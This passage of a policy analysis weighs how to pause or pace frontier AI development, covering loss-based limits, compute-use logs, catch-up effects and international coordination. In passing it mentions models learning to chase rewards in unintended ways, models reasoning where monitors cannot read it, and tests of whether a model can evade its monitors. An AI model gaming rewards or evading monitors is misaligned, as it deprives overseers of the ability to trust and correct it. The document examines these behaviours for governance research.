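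OpenAI is close to that range. Its best unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732 in November. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that the company's loss had been falling by about 0.156 a year since February, seven times as fast as from 2022 to 2025. At that rate, it could reach 0.7 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, by March 2027.

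Kaplan uses loss for research and forecasting but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. First, reinforcement learning can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, but o3 scored 149 on an index of general ability and GPT-4.5 scored 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model.

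Developers can also make the loss look worse than it is, at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for a low loss. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing that letter. An auditor would spot this trick, but subtler changes, such as a different training objective or test data in an unfamiliar format, would be harder to classify as cheating. By contrast, a company would have to damage its product or lie to make its score on an ability index look worse.

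The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining might push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning on smaller models. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning exercises, and a scoring mistake in one can teach a model to chase rewards in unintended ways. Kaplan reported that larger models misbehaved less in automated audits of four recent Claude models, with scores falling from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. The evidence is weak, since the largest model also suspected a test most often. Pachocki has the opposite worry, that models with better pretraining do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors cannot read it.

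The companies' figures are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set.

Anthropic suggests keeping loss as an early warning while also tracking models' scores on a combined index of ability after all training, tests of whether a model can evade its monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research with people still involved. Outside evaluators with access like that of employees would check the results, including those for unreleased models. A company might also wait some days before using a newly trained model for AI research, so that evaluators could examine it first.

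These measures track the danger more closely than a count of operations does, but they would be harder for outsiders to check. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, it could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Even Anthropic's own researchers saw several plausible interpretations of much of that evidence. A legal trigger based on such evidence would lead to long arguments just when a developer needed to stop.

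### What the time would buy

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time could not act as agents or deceive people coherently, so researchers would have had little to study. Current models can do both, and he believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment research before they reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk.

His argument depends on what people do with the time. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a laboratory that spends 50% of its computing power on improving its models, 5% on safety research and 45% on serving customers. At full speed, it would build AI that surpasses the best human experts within 18 months. Gan assumes a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI in the process. If the laboratory moves computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on,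 giving up about two months' worth of customer services, the chance falls to 51%. If the starting chance is 25%, it falls to 14%.

Slowing capability research as well, under the best rule that Gan tested, would cut the chance by less than one further percentage point. Most of the gain in this model comes from doing more safety research. Delay adds little partly because Gan treats some of the danger as building up month by month while powerful models are in use, so slower progress gives researchers more time but also prolongs the exposure. The probabilities are assumptions, and the model has only one laboratory. Gan also finds that slowing research becomes the better choice if customers must give up more services, or if they could not use the computing power freed when research finished.

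A pause that freed no staff or chips for safety work would be hard to defend. Anthropic did have a plan for how to use its six-week delay.

### Where the work could go instead

The first objection is that companies would save up improvements and use them all at once. Suppose a model is 12 months of normal progress away from a dangerous level, and regulators ban larger training runs for a year. Researchers keep working during the ban and save up six months' worth of improvements. When the ban ends, the company applies them in a single month and then needs six more months to reach the dangerous level. The ban has delayed the danger by seven months, but half the progress toward it happened in one month, which gave evaluators less time to react.

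Computing hardware would also accumulate during a pause. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, quarterly sales would be about six times as high after a two-year pause as before it, and a company could resume with much larger training runs.

Larsen and colleagues accept that a limit on loss would cause some of this catch-up growth, but they still favour the limit. Faster progress later is a net harm only if it outweighs the time gained, and regulators could lift the limit gradually. Larsen and colleagues would also restrict research on better training methods, which would reduce the stockpile but be much harder to enforce than a limit on large training runs.

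The next objection is that the work would move abroad. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model in cybersecurity, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. If Chinese developers kept their pace, a halt in the United States alone would erase the American lead in about half a year. They might also slow down, to the extent that they learn from American models. Either way, the lead would cover a six-week delay but fall far short of a two-year one.

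In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with Amodei that the United States has room to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to hold China back. Amodei's main method is export controls on chips. These limit how many models a Chinese company can train and serve, but they do less to stop a single efficient training run.

Now that training takes less computing, the hardest objection to answer is that developers could evade a pause by training models in secret. A reasonable estimate for Nvidia's widely used H100 chip is a sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second. At that rate, a 90-day training run of 10^26 operations takes about 32,000 chips, one of 10^25 takes about 3,200, and one of 10^24 takes about 320. Epoch AI estimated that the world had the equivalent of about 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, so a run of 10^25 would use 0.02% of them. Inspectors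 can find a data centre with 32,000 chips because it needs tens of megawatts of power, but finding 320 chips would mean tracking nearly every rack.

Verification is more promising within companies that accept inspection. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every job on its chips, recording who ran it, on which model and for what purpose. Auditors would check the logs, and the company would publish the share of its computing that goes to improving its models. Dean and Larsen concede that the basic version is too easy to cheat, but believe extra checks could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to mislead. If that means 6% of all computing, a company limited to using 20% for improving its models could be using 26%. The method also requires separating safety research from capability research, and much work belongs to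 both.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first public breakdown of how the company uses its computing power. No company yet publishes such a breakdown under a legal duty, or under a shared definition that would allow comparison between companies.

### Who would have to agree

A halt of a few months would need perhaps five companies to take part. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models, and Meta and Musk's SpaceX have the chips to catch up. All five are American, so Congress could bind them with one law. Without a law, they could face antitrust suits for agreeing to hold back their products. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. According to Karpf, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September proposal,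 but approving of an essay does not commit them to a halt.

A halt of more than about six months would also require China's government to bind at least Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai. In September 2026, the week that Xi Jinping visited Washington, President Trump told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI. The two governments took steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but that is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into data centres. Casar says that some in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement, and his bill would require officials to seek such an agreement.

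A halt lasting years would need the cooperation of almost every country that hosts a few thousand advanced chips, and there are already dozens of them. Controlling the supply of new chips would take far fewer countries, because nearly all the best chips depend on factories in Taiwan, memory from South Korea and the United States, and machines from the Netherlands and Japan. Those governments and China, which is building its own chip industry, could decide who gets new chips, but they could not control the millions already sold.
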